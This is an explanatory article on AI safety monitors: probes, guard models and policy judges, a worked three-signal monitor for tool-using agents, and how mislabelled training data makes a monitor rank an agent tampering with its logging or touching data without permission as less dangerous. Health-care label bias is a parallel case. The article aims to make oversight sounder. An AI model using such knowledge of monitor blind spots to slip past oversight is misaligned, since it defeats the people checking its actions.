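# When a learned safety monitor contradicts its designers' stated criteria, and when to use a hand-set rule instead

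## What a safety monitor learns from its labels

A safety monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and scores or flags them for danger. A company might run one beside a chatbot to catch people asking for help with a cyberattack. It might run another beside an agent, a language model that works in a loop and calls tools such as a file system or an email account, to stop harmful actions before they happen. Developers often train monitors by collecting past cases, attaching a verdict (the label) to each one, and adjusting the program until its scores match the verdicts. But the verdicts may record only part of what the designers care about, so a monitor can match them well and still count a warning sign as evidence of safety.

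Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by the parts of an interaction it receives, how often it runs, and the function that returns a suspicion score. A score above a threshold raises a flag, which leads to a block or human review. Because reviewers can check only a limited amount of harmless traffic, the paper sets a limit on false alarms and asks how much harm a monitor catches within it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the score an "imperfect signal" that carries some information about whether an output is safe.

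### The main kinds

The most readable kind of monitor is a weighted score over named signals, because anyone can print the weights and argue about them. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's plan with nine numbers before the agent carries it out. They include the number of steps, the estimated cost, and whether any step is irreversible, touches something sensitive or deletes something. A fitted formula turns these numbers into a risk score, which works alongside hand-written rules. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) scores agents that operate a desktop computer, using eight signals such as the number of steps and how often the agent writes phrases like "going in circles".

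Trained text classifiers for safety are separate language models, often called guard models, that take in a prompt or a response and return a safety judgment. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as examples. Whatever such a model has learned about a criterion such as permissions is spread across its parameters, so there is no single line to inspect.

Other monitors use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces for every word or word fragment it processes. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers. It needs little extra computation because the monitored model has already produced them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe had a weighted test error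 of 2.64%, against 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use a probe with about 350,000 parameters. Its last step is a weighted sum, as in a score over named signals, but the quantities it adds are learned and have no names.

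Finally, a policy-reading judge is a language model that receives a written policy with each case and returns a verdict under it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) released two such models, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied ready-made policies for them. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies the idea to tool-using agents and returns the rules that a run broke. Policy-reading judges overlap with guard models. Pramod and colleagues point out that guard models also take a policy as input but are often tied to their own categories. The guard models they tested had no category for prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or email hijacks the agent.

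### A monitor with three signals

Take a monitor for a tool-using agent that is small enough to check by hand. After each run it receives three yes-or-no signals: the agent changed its logging settings, it touched data without permission, the run was long. Each signal counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the monitor combines them by logistic regression:

log-odds of danger = b + w₁ × (logging changed) + w₂ × (data without permission) + w₃ × (long run)

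The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. Because the sum is the logarithm of the odds, adding a weight *w* to it multiplies the odds by e^w. A positive weight raises the odds of danger, a negative one lowers them, and a weight of zero leaves them unchanged. The constant *b* sets the score of a run that shows none of the signals.

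Suppose b = −4, w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 0.5. A logging change then multiplies the odds by about 4.5, unauthorised data access by about 7.4, and length by about 1.6.

| Signals present | Log-odds | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Long run | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| Logging changed | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Data without permission | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Logging changed, data without permission | −0.5 | 37.8% |
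| All three | 0.0 | 50.0% |

A threshold of 30% flags only the last two rows. Lowering it to 10% also flags every run that touched data without permission, as well as long runs in which the logging changed. Designers set the threshold themselves, by judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues, for example, counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Moving the threshold changes how many runs are flagged but not how they rank, which the weights determine.

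The weights come from fitting. Each training run has a label *y*, which is 1 for dangerous and 0 for safe, and the monitor gives it a probability *p*. The penalty for that run is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

and training searches for the weights that make the total penalty as small as possible. Giving 2% to a run labelled dangerous costs 3.9; giving it 50% costs 0.7. The probes of Kramár and colleagues and of Alfano and colleagues minimise versions of this same penalty.

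A fitted sign therefore describes the labelled cases. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) fits a three-signal score of this form to predict failures of a language model, and cautions that the signs are associations and do not guarantee the effect of an arbitrary intervention.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. On a synthetic test, Hossain and colleagues' full system flagged 97 of 103 unsafe plans and let 24 of 25 safe ones through, which gives a recall of 94% and a precision of 99%.

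That precision depends heavily on the mix of plans in the test, four out of five of which were unsafe. If only one plan in a hundred were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would flag about 94 unsafe plans and 396 safe ones out of 10,000, and its precision would drop to 19%. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that get flagged), because that measure doesn't depend on how common misuse is.

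Both measures need a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not, because it depends only on the order in which the monitor ranks cases. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.828 when they used eight signals to predict which runs had failed. The total amount of text the agent produced got 0.802 on its own, and the difference was not statistically significant, so a crude measure of length can account for most of a monitor's apparent skill.

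In all of these measures, "dangerous" and "positive" mean that the label was 1. In *Undercurrent* (2026), a probe on the small language model GPT-2 separates toxic comments from the rest with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. A comment counts as toxic if a crowd of raters gave it a toxicity score of at least 0.5, so the AUROC measures how well the probe agrees with that crowd at that cut-off.

### What designers wrote, what they want, what the label records

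This section distinguishes stated commitments, true outcomes, and available labels. A stated commitment is a criterion the designers have written down for what the monitor must treat as dangerous, worse, or irrelevant. For the three-signal monitor, one might be that an unrequested change to the logging settings always makes a run more worrying. The true outcome is what the designers want to detect, perhaps that the agent was doing something harmful, whether or not anyone noticed. The available label is the verdict or recorded outcome used for training, such as a rater's vote on the transcript or an entry in an incident log.

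Commitments, labels and true outcomes can all disagree with one another. Commitments don't fully capture the true outcome because nobody can list every harmful intention beforehand, and Pramod and colleagues conclude that a written safety specification is always incomplete. Labels can differ from the true outcome for more mundane reasons. Kumar and colleagues count a run as failed if its benchmark score is below 0.99, but of their 71 failures, one happened because the model provider's content filter cut the run off and another because the benchmark's grading code crashed. They disclose this, and two cases in 71 hardly affect their results. The mismatch would be larger if someone used those labels to train a monitor for danger, since an agent can fail at a spreadsheet without harming anyone and can succeed at something it should never have done. Label choice bias is the systematic error that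 arises because the label differs from the true outcome, and predicting the label more accurately does not remove it.

The training penalty above depends only on *p* and *y*, so the commitments and the true outcome affect it only as far as the label reflects them. If the labels track the commitments closely, the trained monitor will probably be consistent with them, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained on a hate speech dataset that then flags harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. The hate speech examples also discussed ethnicity, so the detector could fit the labels by learning either pattern.

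### Two ways to contradict the designers

A sign contradiction occurs when a signal that counts as dangerous under the commitments lowers the monitor's danger score. If fitting gives the logging signal a weight of −0.8 instead of 1.5, an agent that only takes data without permission scores 11.9%, while one that also changes its logging scores 5.7%.

An order contradiction occurs when the monitor gives the lower danger score to whichever of two cases is more dangerous under the designers' commitments. For example, if the weight on unauthorised data access is 0.4 and the weight on length is 1.2, a long but otherwise blameless run scores 5.7%, while a short run that accessed data without authorisation scores 2.7%.

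Every weight in that second example is positive, so someone who checked only the signs would find nothing wrong. The example is also plausible, since Kumar and colleagues found that length alone predicted failure well. A sign contradiction, however, usually causes order contradictions too, because adding the warning sign to a run lowers its score.

Developers normally test a monitor on labelled cases that they kept out of training. This catches a monitor that has memorised its training data, but it cannot catch either contradiction if the training labels caused it and the test labels come from the same source. Suppose raters tend to pass runs with logging changes, perhaps because such runs look like routine maintenance. Take 200 held-out runs of similar length, all of which touched data without permission. The logging changed in 100 of them, and the raters marked 5 of those as dangerous,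 compared with 12 of the other 100. A monitor with a positive weight on the logging signal, as the designers intended, gets an AUROC of 0.39 on these runs, which is worse than guessing, while one with a negative weight gets 0.61. The monitor that contradicts its designers therefore scores higher, and collecting more labels from the same raters would only make that result more statistically certain.

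Monitors trained and tested on labels from the same source are easy to find in current work. Alfano and colleagues used a language-model judge to label more than a million pieces of agent transcripts, and labelled the test set the same way. The judge works through a fixed series of policy questions, and pieces on which its possible answers disagree are left unlabelled and excluded from both training and testing. At a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful test pieces, meaning it agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the pieces the judge labelled harmful. They say label quality still needs improvement. They also tested the probe on 1,000 harmful requests from the CyberSecEval benchmark, where it caught 78.7% with thresholds unchanged. Both the labels and the inputs differed (single requests instead of long agent sessions), so it is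 hard to know how much of the drop was due to the labels.

Judges that read a policy are in a somewhat better position because their input includes the commitments, but their developers still grade them against labels. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference labels under every policy supplied. A judge's verdict may also depart from the policy in its input. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* reached 89.30% accuracy on one benchmark of policy violations and 71.82% on another.

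## Writing safety criteria that a monitor can be tested against

A safety policy written in ordinary prose is rarely precise enough to test a monitor against, because competent readers apply it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models OpenAI's published specification for its own models and asked whether various responses complied. Any two of the three agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The scenarios forced a trade-off between two values, so everyday cases would probably produce more agreement.

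Disagreement also arises in everyday cases. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of principles for the model's behaviour. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity, so the judges were less divided than this sounds.

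A testable criterion specifies how the monitor's score on one case must compare with its score on another case or with a fixed number. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought tests of this sort to language software with a method called CheckList. The main advantage, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains, is that the tester can compare two outputs without knowing the correct answer for either. For example, if the criterion is that adding a logging change to a run must not lower its danger score, a tester can show that the monitor violates it without establishing whether the run was harmful.

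### Five kinds of commitment

The monitor gives a run x the score f(x). The table applies five kinds of commitment to the three-signal monitor, whose weights were 1.5 for a logging change (w₁), 2 for touching data without permission (w₂) and 0.5 for a long run (w₃).

| Commitment | General form | In the three-signal monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: more of signal s never lowers the score | f(x, s + δ) ≥ f(x, s) for every x and every δ > 0 | A logging change never lowers the score: w₁ ≥ 0 | Holds |
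| Order: harm A outranks harm B | f(x with A only) > f(x with B only) for every x | Unauthorised data access outranks length: w₂ > w₃ | Holds |
| Priority: no number of milder findings outweighs a severe one | f(one severe finding) > f(all milder findings together) | Unauthorised data access outranks the other two signals combined: w₂ > w₁ + w₃ | Fails, 2 = 2 |
| Irrelevance: feature z must not matter | f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for every x, z and z′ | Length makes no difference: w₃ = 0 | Fails, 0.5 |
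| Threshold: the monitor must flag these cases | f(x) ≥ t for every x in a named set | A run with a logging change and unauthorised data access scores at least 30% | Holds, 37.8% |

Setting the weight on length to zero would repair both failures.

The formula for direction comes from *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020). It compares two runs that differ only in the signal, so it can't be replaced by a comparison of average scores. In the three-signal monitor, unauthorised data access raises the score more than a logging change does. If unauthorised access were rare in runs with logging changes but common in the other runs, the runs with logging changes would have the lower average score, even though the weight on logging is positive.

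The sign of a feature's weight in a weighted sum determines whether the feature raises or lowers the score on every run. In a neural network, the same feature can raise the score for some inputs and lower it for others. Wang and Gupta trained a small network on 19,064 examples to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, it predicted that those with a grade average of 2.7 were more likely to pass than those with 3.5. Its test accuracy was 94.89%, and a simpler model that they constrained never to penalise better grades or test scores got 94.97%, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

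A monitor can also satisfy a direction commitment trivially. If it gives every run a score of 5%, it never lowers a score and never responds to an irrelevant feature. Designers who want a signal to affect the score have to replace "≥" with ">", or add commitments about order and thresholds.

A monitor's weights can all have the right sign and still violate a commitment about their order. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lists the harms and benefits that might follow from answering a prompt and combines them using 28 readable weights. Developers can set the weights from a policy or fit them to labels. When the weights were fitted to 500 prompts labelled harmful or benign, defamation received the highest weight of any category, above child harm. Significant, substantial and major harms also received equal weight. On held-out prompts, the fitted system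 had an AUROC of 0.934. A team that had written down "harm to children outranks defamation" could have found the violation by comparing the weights for those two categories.

A feature that designers call irrelevant can still affect the monitor's output through another signal. Longer runs give an agent more chances to change its logging settings, so a monitor with no weight on length may still flag long runs more often. The formula in the table permits this because it changes length and holds the other signals fixed. Designers who object to this effect need a stronger commitment, such as having the monitor count logging changes per hundred steps.

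A clear definition of harm doesn't settle where to set the threshold. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a policy that defines harmful content clearly but leaves a wide zone where nobody can tell if the content is harmful enough to remove. Naming cases on both sides of the threshold narrows that zone. If the monitor must flag a logging change combined with unauthorised data access, and must not flag length alone, any threshold above 2.9% and up to 37.8% meets both requirements.

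Designers can narrow it further by stating what mistakes cost. If the scores are accurate probabilities, flagging a run is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, which gives

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A 10% threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a 30% threshold a little over twice as bad.

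### How large the weights must be for priority

Suppose a monitor sorts the findings in each run into severe, medium and mild, and scores them 3, 2 and 1. These scores satisfy every order commitment. But a run with four mild findings has a total score of 4, so it goes ahead of a run with one severe finding in the review queue.

To prevent this, one severe finding has to outscore the worst run that contains none. If a run can have at most M medium and L mild findings, the weights must satisfy

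w_medium > L × w_mild

w_severe > M × w_medium + L × w_mild

If M = L = 5 and w_mild is 1, then w_medium must exceed 5, so 6 will do, and w_severe must exceed 5 × 6 + 5 = 35, so 36 will do. These weights are powers of 6, which is one more than the largest count. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes using powers of a sufficiently large constant as the standard way to pick such weights. When each signal is either present or absent, smaller weights such as 8, 4, 2 and 1 suffice, because each weight only has to exceed the sum of those below it.

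The guarantee holds only if runs stay within the assumed limits. A long agent run could easily produce 36 mild findings, which would tie with one severe finding, and if the count has no limit, no finite weights can guarantee that a severe finding outweighs the mild ones. Designers can cap the number of mild findings that count, or drop the weights and compare runs by severe findings first, then by medium ones if those tie, then by mild ones if those tie too. This is called lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary orders words. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which reviews how planners for vehicles handle priorities, calls it the most common of the methods that rank goals, and notes that people often misinterpret weights and have to retune them for each scenario.

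Weights like these are useful only for ranking. In the logistic formula, a weight of 36 would multiply the odds of danger by about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is implausible for any single finding. Strict priority also depends heavily on detecting severe findings accurately, because one false alarm scores 36, more than the 35 scored by a run with five genuine medium findings and five genuine mild ones.

Fitting a weighted sum to data seldom gives some attributes strict priority over others. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, business and sport, after converting every attribute to yes or no. On average, only 17% of the fitted rules had weights that gave strict priority, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% did. Yet in 93% of comparisons, on average, the most heavily weighted attribute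 on which two cases differed led to the same choice as the full sum. If safety data are similar, a random test set will contain few cases that expose a priority violation, so designers will have to construct them.

### Values and factual beliefs

Some commitments express values, for example that leaking medical records is worse than wasting computing time. Others express factual beliefs, for example that agents who change their logging settings are more likely to be doing harm. Data can refute a factual belief but not a value judgment, although they can show that people disagree with the judgment.

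Theumbrella sentence "A logging change always makes a run more worrying" can state a fact or a value. It could mean that such runs more often turn out to be harmful, or that the designers object to an agent tampering with its own records, whatever happens next. The raters discussed earlier marked runs with a logging change as dangerous less often than runs without one. If the designers meant the factual claim, these verdicts are some evidence against it, though only as good as the raters' ability to recognise harm, and the designers should investigate the runs properly. If they meant the value, the verdicts have no bearing on it, and a monitor that learns a negative weight from them is wrong. Designers should therefore record which meaning they intend before they see any fitted weights, since they will be tempted to choose one afterwards.

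Setting a threshold involves both a value judgment and a factual question. Designers have to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but they can use data to check whether a score of 10% corresponds to harm in one run out of ten.

The standard example of keeping values and facts apart is a dispute over police bullets in Denver. In 1974 the city's police decided to replace their conventional round-nosed bullet, arguing that it too often left a person who had been shot able to fire back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, penetrate less, stop people more reliably and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and both sides brought in ballistics experts.

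The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman studied the dispute and then intervened in it, as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Everyone had been arguing for or against particular bullets, without separating what a police bullet should accomplish from what each bullet physically does. As a result, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) write in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, policymakers were acting as unqualified ballistics experts and ballistics experts were acting as poor policymakers.

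Hammond and Adelman separated the questions. They asked the policymakers which dimensions mattered, and the policymakers named stopping effectiveness (the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire) and the probabilities of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each dimension, but not to say which bullet the police should use. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, since both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could do well on it without being the most dangerous.

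The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the three dimensions, so Hammond and Adelman proposed unit weights (equal weights on a common scale). The highest-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the one the police were using and was less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

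Equal weights settled the dispute politically, but they were not neutral. Two of the three dimensions measured nearly the same thing, so harm got about two-thirds of the total weight. The same happens in a monitor when two signals record the same event. In Denver the choice of weights probably mattered less than it seemed. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one. Any rule with positive weights would have picked one of those eight. The winner also beat the old bullet on every dimension, so no such rule could have preferred the old one, and policymakers could have agreed to replace it even if they would never have agreed on the weights.

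A monitor's designers can have policy staff decide which harms are worse and how serious a miss is, and have security engineers estimate which signals accompany which harms. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, put the value choices behind their hand-written security rules into a versioned file, so an auditor can see when one changes. The file also maps security controls to the attacks they hinder. That mapping is largely a factual belief, so an auditor would still have to work out which entries in the file evidence could overturn.

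### When the criteria are incomplete or disputed

A team may be unable to write all this down, and people who accept the same wording may still disagree about cases. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared individual annotators' safety judgments with reference labels. Some annotators marked a response as unsafe when it only deflected a harmful remark, and the paper concludes that the policy was unclear about deflection. Others misunderstood the task and marked safe responses as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, a mistake that clearer instructions can fix.

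Written criteria can also contradict one another. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of the OpenAI models they tested failed to comply with the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models' answers differed most and 0.7% of those where they differed least. They traced many of these failures to conflicting principles. Writing criteria as formulas makes some conflicts easier to find. If one commitment makes length irrelevant, it requires w₃ = 0. If another ranks a long run with a logging change above a short one, it requires w₃ > 0, so no monitor of this form can satisfy both.

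An incomplete set of criteria can still be useful, because it rules some behaviour out. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) specifies the behaviour of self-driving cars with partly ranked rules. In one example, getting past an obstacle ranks above both staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from the obstacle, which are not ranked against each other. Any path that gets past is therefore better than one that stays blocked, but the rules can't compare a path that leaves the lane with one that passes too close. Engineers can later add rankings between existing rules without reversing any strict preference, but a new rule is only guaranteed to preserve those preferences if it ranks below all the others.

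Designers can use the same approach to test most of the three-signal monitor even while they disagree about weights. Its signals allow eight different runs, which form 28 pairs. If the designers agree only that each signal counts towards danger, they can rank the runs in 19 pairs, because in each of those pairs one run has every signal the other has and at least one more. If they also agree that unauthorised data access is worse than a logging change, and that a logging change is worse than length, they can rank the runs in 27. The remaining pair, which tied in the table, compares unauthorised data access alone with a long run that has a logging change.

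Şimşek found something similar in the 51 datasets. When attributes were converted to yes-or-no values, the signs of the fitted weights settled 51% of comparisons on average, and the signs and ranking together settled 87%. These shares fell to 25% and 58% when attributes kept their original numerical values, so signs and ranking will settle fewer comparisons for monitors that use counts or continuous scores.

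When people disagree about the cases themselves, designers can start with the ones everyone judges the same way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses agent runs that people labelled twice, under a strict protocol and a lenient one, and calls a run clear if the two labels agree. A monitor that gets a clear run wrong is wrong under either protocol. But a score on clear runs alone will overstate the monitor's accuracy, because it leaves out the hardest cases.

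When criteria are ambiguous, it helps to argue about examples instead of wording. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) prompts a language model to write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate another. Policymakers can rule on those scenarios and add the rulings to the criteria. He et al. found that rewriting ambiguous rules made judges more consistent, as did telling every judge to use the same method of interpretation. But consistent judges can still be wrong, since five judges told to read a rule narrowly may all miss the same harm.

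A monitor could satisfy every commitment in the table and still miss an attack that shows none of the table's three signals. To discover signals that nobody thought to list, designers need records of what agents did and what happened as a result.

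## Choosing what to predict: the health-care cost case

Records of past cases usually contain several outcomes, and anyone who trains a predictor has to pick one as the label. The best-documented example of this choice going wrong comes from American health care. Hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra help, but its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much patients would cost. Outsiders can rarely study commercial algorithms in detail, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had this one's inputs, scores and training label, along with the patients' medical records (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

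### An accurate prediction of cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to give the places to the patients who will benefit most. Estimating that benefit directly would mean working out how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict those needs. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

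The algorithm in the study predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They measured health by counting active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and also looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests. They then asked if the score was calibrated across the two groups, meaning that patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

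E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The answer depended on which outcome they used for Y.

| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the result does not depend on measuring sickness by the number of conditions a patient has.

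The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, and the difference was still $1,144 after adjusting for specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests several causes, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The study does not measure how much each one contributes.

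Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for patients who can easily see a doctor and $1,500 for patients who can't. Someone with three conditions and easy access costs $6,000, and so does someone with four conditions and poor access. A perfect cost predictor gives them the same score, so a predictor could rank the sicker patient higher only by getting a cost wrong.

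The researchers also estimated how much the bias changed who got help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified for the programme. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which no real algorithm would know in advance.

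### Changing the label

To see the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training procedure and left out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

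| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models would look respectable in an ordinary evaluation, because each found a small group of patients who accounted for several times their proportional share of cost and illness. But the proportion of Black patients in that group nearly doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions. The change would also have done little harm to the main purpose of these programmes, which is to prevent medical crises, since the group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%.

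Doctors did not make up for the use of cost as the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each band of scores but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9%. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant.

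The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. After accounting for risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The paper describes this as a first step and says the collaborators hoped to include improvements in a future version.

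The fault was therefore in the choice of target, not in the fitting. Common responses to bias, such as reweighting the data or moving the threshold, still rely on the labels supplied, according to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review. Label problems made up 19% of the instances of bias the review catalogued, and it found no validated method in the fairness research on diagnostic AI for repairing them once they were in the training data.

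A more recent audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), supports the same diagnosis. It compared two regressions that used the original study's features and differed only in their label. Training on the number of conditions instead of cost narrowed the main gap between patient groups by 0.47 conditions on average. The audit also found that the cost-label model overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check for racial bias alone would have missed. The health-label model did not show this gap.

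Counting chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the original study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so they may have had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the count still understates their needs, though it is a better label than cost.

### Noise, measurement error and missing goals

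Label choice bias is only one way a label can differ from the outcome that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several others, some much less serious.

Random noise is the mildest. Suppose raters give the wrong verdict in a fraction *e* of cases, regardless of what the case looks like. If a case has a true probability *p* of being dangerous, the probability that its label says "dangerous" is

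e + (1 − 2e) × p

As long as *e* is below one half, this rises with *p*, so the noise does not change how cases rank. It slows learning, but more labels help. If raters miss dangerous cases more often than they mislabel safe ones as dangerous, the ranking still holds unless the errors are extreme. However, the predicted probabilities will be too low, and designers who trust them will set the wrong threshold.

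Label errors that vary between groups can change how a model ranks patients. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. These devices missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained on their readings would have the right target, but its labels would be less accurate for Black patients.

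The same thing could happen to the three-signal monitor. Suppose 60% of runs with a logging change are harmful, compared with 40% of other runs. Because a logging change leaves the record incomplete, raters miss half of the harmful runs that have one, but only a tenth of the other harmful runs. The labels then mark 30% of runs with a logging change as harmful and 36% of the others. If logging is the only signal in the formula, its weight should be about 0.81, but fitting to these labels gives about −0.27, which is a sign contradiction even though every rater was looking for the right thing.

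In the cost case, by contrast, the bias would remain even if the insurance records were correct to the dollar, because cost is not the same as need. Guerdan and colleagues still class this as a form of measurement error, because the gap between label and goal has a similar statistical effect whatever its source. The difference between the two cases matters mainly for the remedy, since a better oximeter would fix the oxygen labels, but the cost case needs a different label.

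Courts often use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but some people reoffend without being caught, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. Rearrest is also a selective label, meaning that past decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. A court can observe rearrest for defendants whom a judge released, but not for those who stayed in jail.

Past decisions can also change the outcome itself. If the care programme kept its patients healthy, their later records would make them look as if they had never needed it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

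Omitted payoffs are goals that the label leaves out. A judge deciding on bail cares about the defendant's freedom as well as the risk of reoffending, and even a perfect forecast of that risk doesn't account for freedom. Similarly, even an exact measure of illness would not show which patients the care programme could help, since some very sick people may gain little from an extra nurse. Instead of changing the label, designers may do better to predict each goal separately and decide how to weigh them.

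Collecting more data can even hide these problems. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky took census records that showed who earned more than $50,000 and simulated a "true" outcome on which women did as well as men. They then trained a model using a method that chooses which cases to label next in order to improve both accuracy and fairness. As the method gathered more data, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the simulated outcome. The recorded labels also made men look like the group that the model served worse, so the method selected cases to help the wrong group. The researchers created the mismatch themselves, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. They found the same pattern with real annotators' labels of offensive tweets, though they chose the most biased annotator for each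 tweet.

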